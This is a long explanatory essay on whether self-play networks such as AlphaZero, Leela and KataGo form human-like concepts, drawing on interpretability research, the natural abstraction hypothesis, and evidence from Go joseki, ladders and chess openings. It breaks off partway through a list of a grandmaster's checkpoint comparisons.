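# Whether self-play systems rediscover human concepts in their internal representations

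## How self-play networks learn, and what counts as a concept inside them

In self-play, a game-playing program generates its own training data by playing against itself. The best-known example is DeepMind's AlphaZero, introduced in December 2017, which reached superhuman strength at chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) without learning from human games. Over centuries, people who play these games have named many concepts, such as king safety in chess and ladders in Go, where one capture threat after another leaves a group of stones no escape. Since AlphaZero, researchers have asked whether a network trained by self-play learns the same concepts, different ones that no player has named, or some of each.

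Self-play is a fairer test of whether networks rediscover human concepts than most other kinds of training. Researchers had already found recognisable concepts inside networks that process photographs and text, but those networks learned from material that people made, and often from categories that people chose, so the concepts could have come from the data. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) studied AlphaZero because learning by self-play rules out that explanation, and because it plays better than any human, whereas the earlier networks were not superhuman at their tasks. They also had a practical reason. If a strong network's internal workings bear no relation to human concepts, then an explanation of its decisions in human terms does not describe how it made them.

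### The training loop

Chess engines before AlphaZero relied on human knowledge. Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion, scored a position with a weighted sum of hand-written features such as material, mobility, pawn structure and king safety, and searched tens of millions of positions a second. DeepMind had already dropped human knowledge in Go with AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's direct predecessor. In *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) gave the aim as superhuman performance "with no human input".

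AlphaZero has two parts. One is a policy-value network, a neural network that takes a position and outputs a probability for each possible move, **p**, and an expected result, *v*, between −1 (a loss) and +1 (a win). The other is Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations with the network's help before the program moves. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe a loop that runs as follows:

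1. The network starts with random parameters, so its move probabilities and evaluations are noise.
2. The program plays a game against itself. Before each move, the tree search runs 800 simulations. Each one follows a line of moves out from the current position until it reaches a position new to the search, and the network evaluates that position.
3. The share of simulations that went to each move becomes a second, better set of move probabilities, **π**. The program picks its move from these.
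4. The game ends, and the rules of chess give the result *z*: −1, 0 or +1.
5. Training adjusts the network so that *v* comes closer to the actual result and **p** comes closer to the search's probabilities. The adjusted network plays the next games, and the cycle repeats.

A single formula, the loss that training tries to make small, covers the last step:

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

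The first term penalises wrong forecasts of the result, the second penalises move probabilities that differ from the search's, and the third keeps the parameters θ small. No term refers to pawns, kings or plans. If a concept such as king safety appears in the network, either it helped to predict results or search outcomes, or it was a by-product of learning something else that did.

The loop works because the search usually chooses better moves than the network does alone. Wu (2020), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, gives the selection rule for KataGo, a later Go program whose search closely resembles AlphaZero's. At each step, a simulation takes the move with the highest value of

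$$V + 1.1 \, P \, \frac{\sqrt{N_{\text{total}}}}{1 + N}$$

where *V* is the average evaluation found beyond that move so far, *P* is the network's probability for it, *N* is the number of simulations it has already had, and *N*<sub>total</sub> is the number that all the moves have had together. Suppose the total is 100. A favourite with *V* = 0.55, *P* = 0.6 and 80 simulations scores about 0.63. An outsider with *V* = 0.50, *P* = 0.1 and only 5 simulations scores about 0.68, so the outsider gets the next look. If its evaluation holds up, it collects more simulations, and training then raises the network's own probability for moves like it. At the very start there is nothing sensible to build on, and the only reliable signal comes from positions where the game is over and the rules settle who won. Everything else in the finished network grows back from there.

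### A 20-block chess network

Later work on AlphaZero's concepts starts from the version that McGrath and colleagues trained. Its input is a stack of 119 grids, each 8 by 8 like the board. For the current position and each of the seven before it, twelve grids mark where each side's six kinds of piece stand and two record repetitions. The remaining seven grids hold the side to move, castling rights and two move counters.

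The stack passes through 20 blocks. Each block outputs 8 × 8 × 256 numbers, or 256 per square and 16,384 in total. Researchers look for concepts in these numbers, which are called the block's activations. Each block adds the output of two small filters to its input, and each filter combines a square's numbers only with those of its immediate neighbours. A bishop's threat along a full diagonal therefore takes several blocks to register. After the twentieth block, one branch computes the move probabilities and another computes the expected result.

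Training ran for one million steps. Each step used 4,096 positions drawn from the most recent million from self-play. Random noise in the move probabilities and some random choice among the opening moves kept the games from repeating. Every 1,000 steps, self-play switched to the newest parameters, and the researchers saved a copy, or checkpoint. The checkpoints let them look for a concept at each stage of training as well as at each block.

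The search needs the rules of chess to work out which position follows a move and whether a game has ended, and the rules also fix the format of the input and output. Silver and colleagues list only a few other things the designers supplied: the grid layout, the typical number of legal moves (which sets the amount of noise) and a cap on game length. The program gets no human games, opening book, endgame tables or human evaluations of positions, nor even the beginner's rule that a queen is worth more than a knight. "No human knowledge" is a fair description if it means knowledge of how to play well. The designers still chose a network that handles neighbouring squares more easily than distant ones, and that choice may affect which concepts form.

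### How strong these programs are, and which ones the evidence comes from

Elo ratings measure playing strength. A gap between two ratings translates into the share of points that the stronger player should score, with a draw counting as half:

$$\text{expected score of A} = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(e_B - e_A)/400}}$$

Players with equal Elo ratings are each expected to score 50 per cent against the other. When KataGo won 239 of 400 games against ELF OpenGo, another self-play program, Wu estimated the gap at 69 points. Elo ratings are relative, and they understate differences among very strong chess players because so many of their games are drawn.

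*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reports that AlphaZero won 155 and lost 6 of 1,000 games against Stockfish. AlphaZero searched about 60,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million, so its network has to supply much more of the judgement. The paper also reports that independent training runs reached similar strength, though two networks could play equally well and still work differently inside. The superhuman results come from the network and the search together, but most studies of concepts look at the network alone, which McGrath and colleagues compare to the intuitive side of chess.

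DeepMind has kept AlphaZero's code and games private, so much of the evidence comes from programs outsiders built on the same design. One of these, Leela Zero, is an open copy of AlphaGo Zero. Its makers estimated that repeating the original training would take about 1,700 years on ordinary hardware, so they spread the work across volunteers' computers. The network's input contains only the stones on the board, their recent history and the side to move.

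KataGo also starts from random play and uses no outside games, but it needs far less computing, having trained for 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics processors. Unlike AlphaZero, it receives some hand-made Go features as input, including ladders. The network also learns to predict who will own each point of the board at the end of the game. Because the designers built in these concepts, finding them inside the network would not show that it rediscovered them.

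The chess program Leela Chess Zero was inspired by AlphaZero and has since become stronger than it, according to Leela Chess Zero's *What is Lc0?* Its newer networks are transformers, the design behind language models, in which any square can exchange information directly with any other. Leela Chess Zero's *Transformer Progress* (2024) reports that one of them is 270 Elo points stronger than the project's best network of the older type when both play without search, which is an expected score of about 83 per cent by the formula above. Agreement between AlphaZero and a transformer would be harder to attribute to a shared architecture.

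### Two definitions of a concept

McGrath and colleagues define a concept as a function from positions to numbers. "Has the bishop pair" returns 1 if the player to move has a bishop on each colour of square, and 0 otherwise. Mobility returns a score for how freely one side's pieces can move compared with the other's. Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position also counts as a concept. The definition is convenient because a computer can calculate such functions for a hundred thousand positions and check each against the network. But somebody has to write each function first, so this method can only find concepts people already thought to look for. It also replaces the human idea with a programmer's version of it. Stockfish's formula for king safety is one attempt to define that idea, and no grandmaster evaluates positions exactly as Stockfish does.

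*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) defines a concept differently, as a unit of knowledge that helps with some task and contains nothing irrelevant to that task. For example, someone who has grasped the concept of a beak can pick out beaks on birds they have never seen. The test is therefore whether another player, human or machine, does better on new positions after studying examples of the concept, which doesn't need a name or a formula. This definition suits the search for ideas that chess players lack. It also covers plans that unfold over several moves, which a function of a single position captures poorly.

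Neither definition specifies what makes a concept human. In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) gives a workable criterion, which is that at least one person uses the concept and can communicate effectively about it. On that view, the set of human concepts changes over time, and a century ago it did not include *smartphone*.

### Four questions

Researchers in this field often use three tools. A probe is a simple model trained to predict a concept's value from a network's activations. A concept vector is a direction in the space of activations that researchers take to stand for one concept, so that a position further along it has more of the concept. In an intervention, researchers change the activations while the network is running to see whether its output changes. Researchers who use probes and concept vectors usually assume that a concept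 lies along a straight line in the space of activations. Schut and colleagues call this a strong assumption with a surprising amount of evidence behind it, and accept that they may miss concepts that the network stores in some other way.

With these tools researchers try to answer four questions that are easy to run together. Take the concept "the opponent's queen can be captured".

A probe can show whether a concept can be read out of a network's activations. The board position already determines whether, for example, the queen can be captured, and processing it adds no information. A successful probe shows that the network has put that information into a form a simple model can pick up. McGrath and colleagues therefore compare their probes with probes on the raw input. They also acknowledge that no particular accuracy establishes that a concept is present.

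A network's activations can contain information that doesn't affect its move. Freiesleben holds that part of a network represents a concept only if it responds when the concept is present and if removing or altering it changes what the concept does for the prediction. Testing the second condition requires editing either the board or the activations. Editing the board can change more than the concept being tested. For example, moving a threatened queen to safety puts its own king in check if the queen was shielding it. Editing the activations avoids this problem, but it can put the network in a state that no real position would produce, and the output may then be incoherent.

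**Does it match the human concept on unusual positions?** The network might track something that accompanies a capturable queen in ordinary games but not in unusual ones. Freiesleben recalls an image classifier that distinguished huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. McGrath and colleagues tested their probes on held-out positions, but those came from the same archive of human games as the training positions, so a good score is weak evidence of how the probes would perform on positions that people rarely reach.

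People can easily learn some of the concepts a network has learned, such as when a queen can be captured. Whether they can learn a long manoeuvre that no chess book describes is an open question that only an experiment with players can settle. The network might rely on a pattern too intricate for anyone to pick up from examples. Players might also get better at guessing the program's moves without grasping the idea behind them.

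### Where human and machine knowledge overlap

Schut and colleagues represent human knowledge and machine knowledge as two overlapping circles, *H* and *M*. The overlap, *M* ∩ *H*, is shared knowledge, *H* − *M* is knowledge only humans have, and *M* − *H* is knowledge found only in machines. They argue that most research on understanding networks has looked only at the overlap and has tried to fit everything in the machine into it.

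Their best-known example from the machine's side is move 37, which DeepMind's earlier program AlphaGo played in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move surprised Lee and the commentators, but it is an imperfect example for self-play because that version of AlphaGo began its training on human games.

The picture is useful as long as readers don't take its borders too literally. Where a concept belongs depends on which of the four questions is being asked. For example, a probe may place a concept in the overlap, and an intervention may then show that the network doesn't use it. Many of the ideas that Schut and colleagues extracted combine familiar chess principles in unfamiliar ways, so it is hard to say which circle they belong to. The border also moves, because an idea from AlphaZero becomes a human concept by Freiesleben's definition once a grandmaster has learned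 it and can explain it to someone else.

Drawing the circles also doesn't show how large the overlap is. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, many different learners in the same world converge on largely the same high-level concepts, so the overlap should be large.

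## Theories of why separate learners would share concepts or not

The natural abstraction hypothesis comes from John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher who wanted to know whether an AI would have concepts of the things people care about, such as trees and friends. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (Wentworth, 2021) divides it into three claims. The first is that, for most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system contains everything about it that matters far away. The second is that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language. The third is that a wide variety of learners come to use roughly the same concepts.

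A gear, for example, contains many jostling atoms, but anyone predicting the rest of the gearbox needs only the gear's angle of rotation. Balls bouncing in a closed box show why so few details matter. Their total energy, their number and the volume of the box stay fixed, while tiny uncertainties about their positions grow until nobody can tell where any ball is. Every learner predicting the box an hour from now therefore has only the same fixed quantities to go on.

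*Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023) breaks the hypothesis into nine smaller claims, two of which matter a good deal for chess and Go. One is that natural concepts form a roughly discrete set. A gear's speed and its temperature are both natural, but the countless blends of the two are not. The other is that any general-purpose learner can acquire any natural concept, unless it is too complex for that learner. This does not require every mind to have every concept. Someone who has never seen snow lacks the concept, but could learn it from very few examples.

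### Natural latents

Wentworth later turned part of this into a theorem with David Lorell, in *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025). A latent is a variable that a model uses to explain its observations but doesn't observe directly, such as temperature in a model of moving molecules. Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, assign the same probabilities to everything they might observe in two parts of the world, *X*<sub>1</sub> and *X*<sub>2</sub>. Their models may still contain quite different latents. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's is.

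Their answer is that Alice's latent, Λ, has to meet two conditions. The first is mediation, which means that the two parts are independent for anyone who knows Λ:

$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\, P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$$

The other is redundancy, which means that either part alone is enough to work out Λ:

$$\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$$

A latent that meets both conditions is a natural latent. For example, temperature is a natural latent for two well-separated chunks of a gas at equilibrium. Either chunk alone is enough to determine the temperature, and once it is known, the molecules in one chunk provide no further information about those in the other. Real cases meet the conditions only approximately, so Wentworth and Lorell allow for errors, measured in bits. The redundancy error is the uncertainty about Λ that remains after seeing only one of the parts.

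If Alice's latent is natural and Bob's meets at least the mediation condition, then Bob's latent determines Alice's. Bob's latent must contain all the information the two parts share, since otherwise they would still be correlated once it was known. Alice's latent is part of that shared information, because each part reveals it, so Bob's latent must contain it, perhaps along with much else. If Bob's latent is natural too, then Alice's also determines Bob's, and the two latents carry the same information.

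Only natural latents give Alice this guarantee. Bob could use *X*<sub>1</sub> itself as his latent, since anyone who knows *X*<sub>1</sub> learns nothing more about it from *X*<sub>2</sub>. He could also use *X*<sub>2</sub>. For the guarantee to hold in both cases, Alice needs a latent that *X*<sub>1</sub> and *X*<sub>2</sub> each determine on their own, which is the redundancy condition.

### A coin that two observers model differently

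Alice and Bob both predict the flips of a coin whose bias is unknown, with every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely at the start. Alice uses a model whose latent variable is the bias. Bob uses a neural network that nobody has looked inside. They always quote the same odds.

*Natural Latents: The Concepts*, an earlier essay on the theory, warns that no natural latent exists for only three flips, each treated as a separate part. The flips are independent given the bias, but no single flip reveals the bias. A single flip reveals only its own result, and knowing that result doesn't make the other flips independent. If the first flip was heads, the chance of heads on the third is 3/4 when the second was also heads and 1/2 when it was tails.

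With 1,000 flips split into two halves, the bias does qualify. Either half gives an estimate of it with a standard error of about two percentage points, and for someone who knows the bias, one half gives no further information about the other. If some activations in Bob's network account for everything the halves have in common, those activations must encode the bias. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* draws the same conclusion for a die, and adds that if either half is also enough to estimate those activations, they carry the same information as the bias. A researcher may then label them "the bias" even though nobody told the network about it.

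Wentworth and Lorell also calculate the error for a cruder summary, which side came up more often, using two batches of 1,000 flips. At the start, there is one bit of uncertainty about the majority side of the first batch. Seeing the second batch reduces this to an average of 0.058 bits, mostly from coins that are close to fair. The theorem's bound is twice this error, so any latent that makes the batches independent leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority side.

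Bob's network must therefore contain the majority side, at least approximately. But the majority side is not itself a natural latent, because it omits information that helps predict the second batch. Someone who knows only that the first batch was mostly heads would not know to expect about 900 heads in the second, as they would if they knew the first had 900. Similarly, when researchers find a coarse human concept inside a game-playing network, the network may represent something much finer.

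### What the theory leaves open

Chan, Lang and Jenner's critique came before the 2025 theorem, but some of it still stands. They pointed out that no theorem showed that learners converge on the same concepts, which is the hypothesis's central claim. They also objected that the results described infinite distances, whereas useful concepts belong to particular scales. For example, a gear's speed matters to someone a few feet away but not to someone in another galaxy.

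Another objection is that how much information the parts of a system share depends on how the system is divided. Suppose two particles are always on the same side of a line. Their positions share information, since each reveals the side, but their centre of mass and the distance between them share none. Physicists use both descriptions, and the theory gives no reason to prefer one.

The objection most relevant to neural networks is that two learners could have "the same" concept in the theory's sense but encode it so differently that neither could use the other's version. Information theory counts a scrambled message as containing the original even if unscrambling it would take longer than the age of the universe. People who hope that an AI will share our concepts expect translation between its concepts and ours to be fairly easy, and the theorems don't address that.

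Wentworth accepted the points about encoding and infinite distances, and largely accepted that several key claims lacked theoretical support. He disagreed about the division into parts, arguing that the world's local structure of cause and effect strongly favours some divisions over others. His critics doubted this, since the centre of mass is a reasonable thing to track.

The 2025 theorem is an advance because it handles finite errors, but it assumes that Alice and Bob have already agreed on the two parts, and it still measures only information. It also does not show that a learner will form natural latents at all. To support that, Wentworth and Lorell offer the intuition that a system with limited capacity will tend to keep the smallest summary that is enough for its task.

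Chan, Lang and Jenner survey experiments on convergence and find mixed evidence. They count the human chess concepts that McGrath and colleagues found in AlphaZero as evidence for convergence. They cite work by Chughtai, Chan and Nanda as evidence against it. In that work, small networks trained on a kind of algebra called group composition learned different representations, in different orders, even when they shared an architecture and saw the data in the same sequence. Networks that learn chess could also differ in this way, given that these networks did so on a small, exact mathematical task.

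### The expectation of alien concepts

Some researchers expect AI concepts to diverge from human ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that an AI does not build its thoughts from the concepts people use. He expects those thoughts to translate badly into human terms even if researchers could read them. He forecasts this rather than deriving it, but there are reasons to take the forecast seriously.

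One reason to doubt that separate learners would share concepts is that networks already use non-human concepts in tasks that people set them. Freiesleben concludes that networks probably learn both human and non-human concepts, and cites image classifiers that predict the right label partly from textures people don't use. A self-play network has no human photographs or labels to learn from, so there is even less to steer it towards human concepts.

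People also form different concepts when they have different tools for the same job. Traditional Polynesian navigators imagined a reference island off to one side of their route and tracked its position against the stars as they sailed. Some Western anthropologists, who were used to charts, mistook the island for an emergency harbour. In chess, the tools available to a person and to a program with tree search differ at least as much.

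Chris Olah, who has led much of the research into the insides of neural networks, has a conjecture that agrees in part with each side. As Evan Hubinger described it in a 2019 post on Olah's views, very simple models are easy to understand, and somewhat stronger ones are harder because they have only muddled versions of useful concepts. As models approach human ability, their concepts become crisp and recognisable, so the models become easier to understand. Beyond human ability, their concepts become increasingly alien, and the models become harder to understand again.

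The curve is a sketch with no data behind it. Self-play programs are a good place to look for it because they go from random to superhuman play in a single training run. But a program's rating reflects its search as well as its network, so the network alone may be nearer the peak of the curve than the rating suggests.

### Why agreement between machines is not enough

Other researchers have compared networks with one another instead of with people. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed that as models become more capable, they tend towards a shared statistical picture of reality, even when they learn from different kinds of data and for different purposes. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. The evidence comes from measures of how similarly two networks arrange the same inputs.

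Gröger, Wen and Brbić have since challenged the strongest version of the claim that representations converge. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) reports that the evidence for convergence of whole representations became much weaker once the similarity measures were calibrated for model size. The models still matched in which inputs they placed close together, and Gröger and colleagues call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. In chess, for example, two networks might both place rook endgames near one another but differ in where they place them relative to queen endgames.

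If that holds for chess networks, a concept vector from one may be useless in another, even if both networks group positions the same way. Any remaining agreement between models may also come from the human-made photographs and text they learned from. Self-play rules out that explanation, so agreement between two self-play programs would be better evidence.

Even perfect agreement between networks would not show that people can understand their representations. Pierucci and colleagues treat three questions as independent: what form a representation takes, whether other networks share it, and whether it translates into human concepts. Two networks could learn the same distinction without any person having a concept for it. Pierucci and colleagues call such a distinction a xeno-representation. They write about language models but think the problem applies to neural networks in general.

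They also distinguish finding a representation from interpreting it. A researcher might locate a pattern of activations in a chess network, measure when it occurs, and show that removing it ruins the program's endgames, all without knowing what the pattern represents.

Pierucci and colleagues support the possibility with an argument about infinite sets. There are only as many finite descriptions as whole numbers, but an idealised network has infinitely many internal states, and those states have more possible properties than there are whole numbers. Some properties must therefore have no description. Pierucci and colleagues accept that this does not show that any trained network uses such a property. The argument is weaker still for chess, because the number of chess positions is finite and a list of positions could in principle define any property of them. An alien chess concept would be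 one whose shortest description is too long for a person to learn, which is a matter of degree.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, state the hopeful view as a conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. It holds that people can understand the algorithms by which networks succeed on new cases. A network can only succeed on new cases by picking up regularities, and regularities allow shorter descriptions. But they point out that a short description can still explain nothing, as with a compressed computer file. They also argue that research into the mechanisms of networks would be intractable if the principle were false, which is a reason to hope it is true but isn't evidence for it.

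### Applying the theories to chess and Go

Board games are an awkward test of a hypothesis about the physical world. Distance and noise obscure most physical detail, but in chess a bishop can act from corner to corner, and moving a pawn one square can turn a win into a draw.

Some features of a position last much longer than others. Wentworth and Lorell describe processes in which one part of the state persists while the rest gets scrambled, and they expect the persistent part to be an approximate natural latent between the beginning and the end. In chess, pawns never move backwards, bishops stay on squares of one colour, and captured pieces stay off the board unless a promotion replaces them. In Go, stones stay where they are unless the opponent captures them. By this reasoning, separate learners are most likely to share the concepts of material, pawn structure and the safety of groups,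 and less likely to share the concept of a mating threat that disappears after one move.

The theorem itself doesn't strictly apply to either game, for at least three reasons:

- Alice and Bob have to agree in their predictions. AlphaZero's network forecasts the results of games between copies of AlphaZero, and a grandmaster who forecast the same games would often give different odds. Where the program understands more than people do, the disagreement is likely to be greatest, so the theorem gives least help with the concepts that only machines have.
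- Mediation is too easy to satisfy. A full description of the current position, including details such as castling rights, makes the earlier moves irrelevant to what the rules allow next. If past and future are the two parts, a network could meet the condition by copying its input. All the theorem would then establish is that the position determines the concept, which is true of every concept that is a function of the position.
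- Neither game hides any information. A chess position already settles whether White can force a win, although nobody may be able to work it out. What separates a master from a beginner is computation, and this makes the encoding objection as serious here as it could be anywhere.

So for games the theory is a source of informed guesses, and it has to earn support from experiments.

Human players and self-play programs share the same board, rules and aim of winning, which is the main reason to expect them to share concepts. If their concepts match, the simplest explanation is that the game itself favours those concepts. Freiesleben makes a similar argument about concepts in general, that if networks develop the same ones as people, this suggests people also form them by solving prediction problems and have no special inborn sense for the real divisions in nature.

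However, AlphaZero and people play under quite different conditions. AlphaZero's network learns to predict the result of a search, so it can use a pattern whose benefit appears only after long calculation, and it has thousands of numbers per block for tracking that pattern. People need concepts that reduce how much they must calculate and are few enough to hold in mind.

Self-play programs and human players also face different opponents. A program that plays itself learns which positions are hard for that program to defend, while human players learn what is hard for people and choose complicated positions because a tired opponent may go wrong in them. Clocks add to the difference, since a plan that is easy to carry out in the last five minutes has an advantage for a person that doesn't matter to a program with a fixed number of simulations per move. Independent self-play programs share these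 conditions with each other but not with people, so they may agree among themselves more than any of them agrees with human players.

### What each theory predicts

None of these theories included predictions about chess or Go, so the predictions below are inferences from them. "Extraction" means taking concepts out of a network without starting from a human label.

| Evidence | Natural abstraction | Alien concepts | Olah's curve |
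|---|---|---|---|
| Probes | Lasting features such as material are easy to read from any strong network, and the readings hold up on unusual positions | Probes do little better than they would on the raw board, or do well only on ordinary positions | Human concepts get easier to read during training, then harder once the network passes human ability |
| Extraction | Most of what the network uses already has a human name, and the rest is a limited set of distinct ideas | Experts cannot describe much of what decides the network's moves | The part that experts cannot describe grows with the network's strength |
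| Teaching | Strong players pick up a new idea from a few examples and use it in fresh positions | Players copy the moves they were shown and do no better in fresh positions | Ideas from a slightly superhuman network are teachable, and those from a far stronger one are not |
| Failures | Basic concepts stay sound in positions the program rarely meets | The program misjudges positions that an ordinary club player would get right | No clear prediction |

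The Aristotelian hypothesis also predicts that two networks from separate training runs should represent the same positions as similar, even if their concept vectors don't transfer from one to the other. The hypothesis makes no prediction about people.

Probes are the least helpful evidence for telling the theories apart. Most people who expect alien concepts would agree that a chess network registers a missing queen, and the coin example shows how a network can contain a coarse human concept as a by-product of something finer. Probe readings on unusual positions are more informative, because a feature that only correlates with the concept may fail there.

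Teaching machine concepts to human players is a stricter test. If players learn a concept and apply it to new positions, humans can understand it. Failure is harder to interpret, because the concept may be alien to humans or the examples may have been poor. Researchers who filter out concepts that look impossible to teach will also make machine concepts seem more learnable than they are.

Failures to learn human concepts could do the most damage to the natural abstraction hypothesis, but its defenders can reply that a program may lack a concept for a kind of position it has never encountered, just as someone from the tropics may lack the concept of snow. That is a fair explanation for rare patterns, but it wouldn't explain why a Go program misjudged whether a large group of stones was alive, since that question comes up in almost every game.

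## What self-play systems' openings and moves show

Players could study the games of self-play programs for years before researchers looked inside the networks. If the game itself favours certain concepts, as the natural abstraction hypothesis would suggest, a program that starts from random moves should eventually play many of the moves that strong players recommend, though not necessarily in the order that people discovered them.

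### Corner sequences in Go

Go players usually begin in the corners, where territory is easiest to secure. Over the centuries they have worked out joseki, standard corner sequences that give both sides a fair result. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) covers the 4.9 million games that AlphaGo Zero played against itself during a three-day training run. It gives the hour at which each of five professional joseki first appeared and plots how often the program played it afterwards. The plots are better evidence than the first appearances, because the program chose its early moves partly at random and a short sequence can turn up by luck in millions of games.

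The corner sequence that AlphaGo Zero played most often changed during training. At 10 hours, it was one that included a weak move. At 47 hours, it was the 3-3 invasion, in which a player enters the opponent's corner at the point on the third line from each edge. Professionals often play this sequence too, but AlphaGo Zero later replaced it with a new variation. By the end of the run, the program favoured several previously unknown variants.

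The paper supports a narrower claim than DeepMind's (2017) description of the program as accumulating thousands of years of human knowledge in a few days. The researchers chose the paper's five joseki as examples, so these don't show how many other standard sequences the program never played. Silver and colleagues also credit the program with discovering territory, influence, initiative and life and death (whether a group of stones can avoid capture), but they support this with sample games instead of counts. After 3 hours of training, the program grabbed stones greedily, much as a human beginner does. After 19 hours, its games showed the basics of life and death, influence and territory. After 70 hours, it played a balanced game that involved several battles and ended in a half-point win for White.

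### Why ladders came late

Ladders are among the first things a human beginner learns, but AlphaGo Zero understood them only much later in its training. In *ELF OpenGo*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) studied this delay by testing their own reimplementation of AlphaZero for Go on 100 ladder positions throughout training. Its error rate rose and fell, and it was still making mistakes near the end. Quadrupling the search from 1,600 to 6,400 simulations per move helped but did not eliminate the mistakes. An earlier version of the program had already beaten four of the world's top 30 professionals by 20 games to 0, although its evaluations sometimes dropped suddenly during those games. The researchers attribute these drops partly to the program's weakness with ladders.

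A ladder can run across the whole board, and a single stone far from where it starts can decide whether it works. People see that the same zigzag repeats and follow it to the edge. Tian and colleagues suspect that a network built from small local filters has no natural way to represent this repetition, so it memorises particular cases. Facebook AI Research (2019), announcing the work, suggests that each extra length of ladder needs extra training. It adds that the search also struggles, because it samples moves by probability and a ladder requires every move to be right. If the search had a 95 per cent chance of choosing each correct move, it would get a sequence of 30 right only about 21 per cent of the time.

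If that diagnosis is correct, the delay comes more from the design of the network and the search than from the lack of human games. The delay still causes some difficulty for the natural abstraction hypothesis. The hypothesis allows that a concept may be too complex for a particular learner, but ladders are simple for people and hard for this kind of network, so a concept's complexity depends partly on the learner.

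Tian and colleagues also checked whether the program learned the end of the game before the beginning, which they expected because learning has to work backward from finished games. The first 60 moves did lag behind, but moves 61 to 120 improved at almost the same rate as moves 121 to 180. The researchers call the trend weak. Facebook AI Research's announcement overstates it by describing the program as learning in the opposite direction from human players.

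### First moves in chess

McGrath and colleagues compared AlphaZero's openings during training with five centuries of recorded human chess. For AlphaZero they used the network's own move probabilities, without any search. White has 20 legal first moves, and they measured how widely the choice was spread with entropy, in bits:

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{20} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here *p<sub>i</sub>* is the probability of move *i*. The effective number of moves, 2<sup>*H*</sup>, is the number of equally likely moves that would be just as hard to predict.

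| Player | Entropy (bits) | Effective number of first moves |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, untrained | 4.32 | 20 |
| AlphaZero after a million steps, three runs | 2.76, 2.81 and 3.02 | 6.8, 7.0 and 8.1 |
| People, 1400–1800 | 0.33 | 1.3 |
| People, end of the twentieth century | 1.87 | 3.7 |

AlphaZero's range of opening moves narrowed as it trained, while the range people played widened over time. Much of this difference follows from their starting points. An untrained network plays at random, whereas the players in the earliest records already shared a tradition, and nearly all of them opened with 1. e4 (moving the king's pawn two squares), though that figure comes from only 135 games. McGrath and colleagues leave the cause open, but they point out that the human archive mostly records fairly expert players as a group, while AlphaZero's record follows a single player developing from its first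 random games.

The final figures for AlphaZero probably overstate how many first moves it rates highly, because the noise in its training games trained the network to give every move some probability. Entropy also doesn't measure which moves are popular, so two players could have the same entropy and never choose the same opening.

The network's opening moves match human practice quite well. Its move probabilities stayed close to uniform for about the first 25,000 training steps. McGrath and colleagues saw familiar openings take over between 25,000 and 60,000 steps, a span covering 3.5 per cent of the full run. The network settled on 1. e4 and 1. d4, the two most common first moves in human play. Its combined probability for four standard replies to 1. e4 rose from 20 to 80 per cent. After 1. e4 e5, it briefly gave weight to two second moves for White, then dropped one and kept the standard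 knight move.

This burst began while the network was still learning roughly what each piece is worth, as its evaluations of positions show. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network needed this basic knowledge to tell a good opening from a bad one. Training had used up the random games that filled the initial training data within 250 steps, so those games alone do not explain the delay. The timing also depends on settings such as how often self-play switches to the newest parameters.

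### The Ruy Lopez in four training runs

People have studied the Ruy Lopez for centuries. Both sides advance the king's pawn and bring out a knight, and White's bishop then attacks Black's knight. Black's two main replies are 3...a6, a pawn move that challenges the bishop, and 3...Nf6, the Berlin defence, which brings out the other knight. For many years experts thought the Berlin slightly worse. Vladimir Kramnik, who was world champion from 2000 to 2007 and co-wrote the AlphaZero study, advocated it at the top level, and many players now consider the two replies equally good.

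McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times from different random starting parameters. By the end of training, the network gave the Berlin 92.8 and 88.9 per cent of its probability in two runs, and gave 3...a6 89.2 and 85.8 per cent in the other two. No run gave more than 1.3 per cent to 3...Bc5, another reply the researchers tracked.

All four runs therefore found a reply that human experts recommend, and the split between them supports the experts' view that neither reply is clearly better. But each run committed to one reply, often early in training. McGrath and colleagues take this as evidence that there are several paths to mastery, even for the same program. Averaged over the four runs, the Berlin gets 49 per cent and 3...a6 gets 45 per cent. This looks much more like a community of players with different preferences, so a single training run may be better compared with one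 grandmaster than with the whole record of human games.

The search rule suggests how a run could keep preferring one reply. When two moves have the same average evaluation, they get simulations roughly in proportion to the probabilities the network already assigns them, and training then preserves those proportions. A preference that began because the network once handled one kind of position better could survive after that advantage disappeared. The choice between the two replies would then reflect the run's history and be very weak evidence about the network's concepts.

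### Kramnik's reading of the games

Kramnik also examined 100 games from each of three pairings of successive checkpoints. He gave his assessment before seeing the study's other results, so they could not influence it.

- **16,000 against 32,000 steps.** The earlier version had a crude sense of material and lost pieces in bad exchanges. The later one understood material well and won all 100 games.
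- **32,000 against 64,000 steps.** The main difference was king safety in unbalanced positions. The earlier version underestimated its opponent's attacks and overestimated its own. It won 1 game, drew 20 and lost 79.
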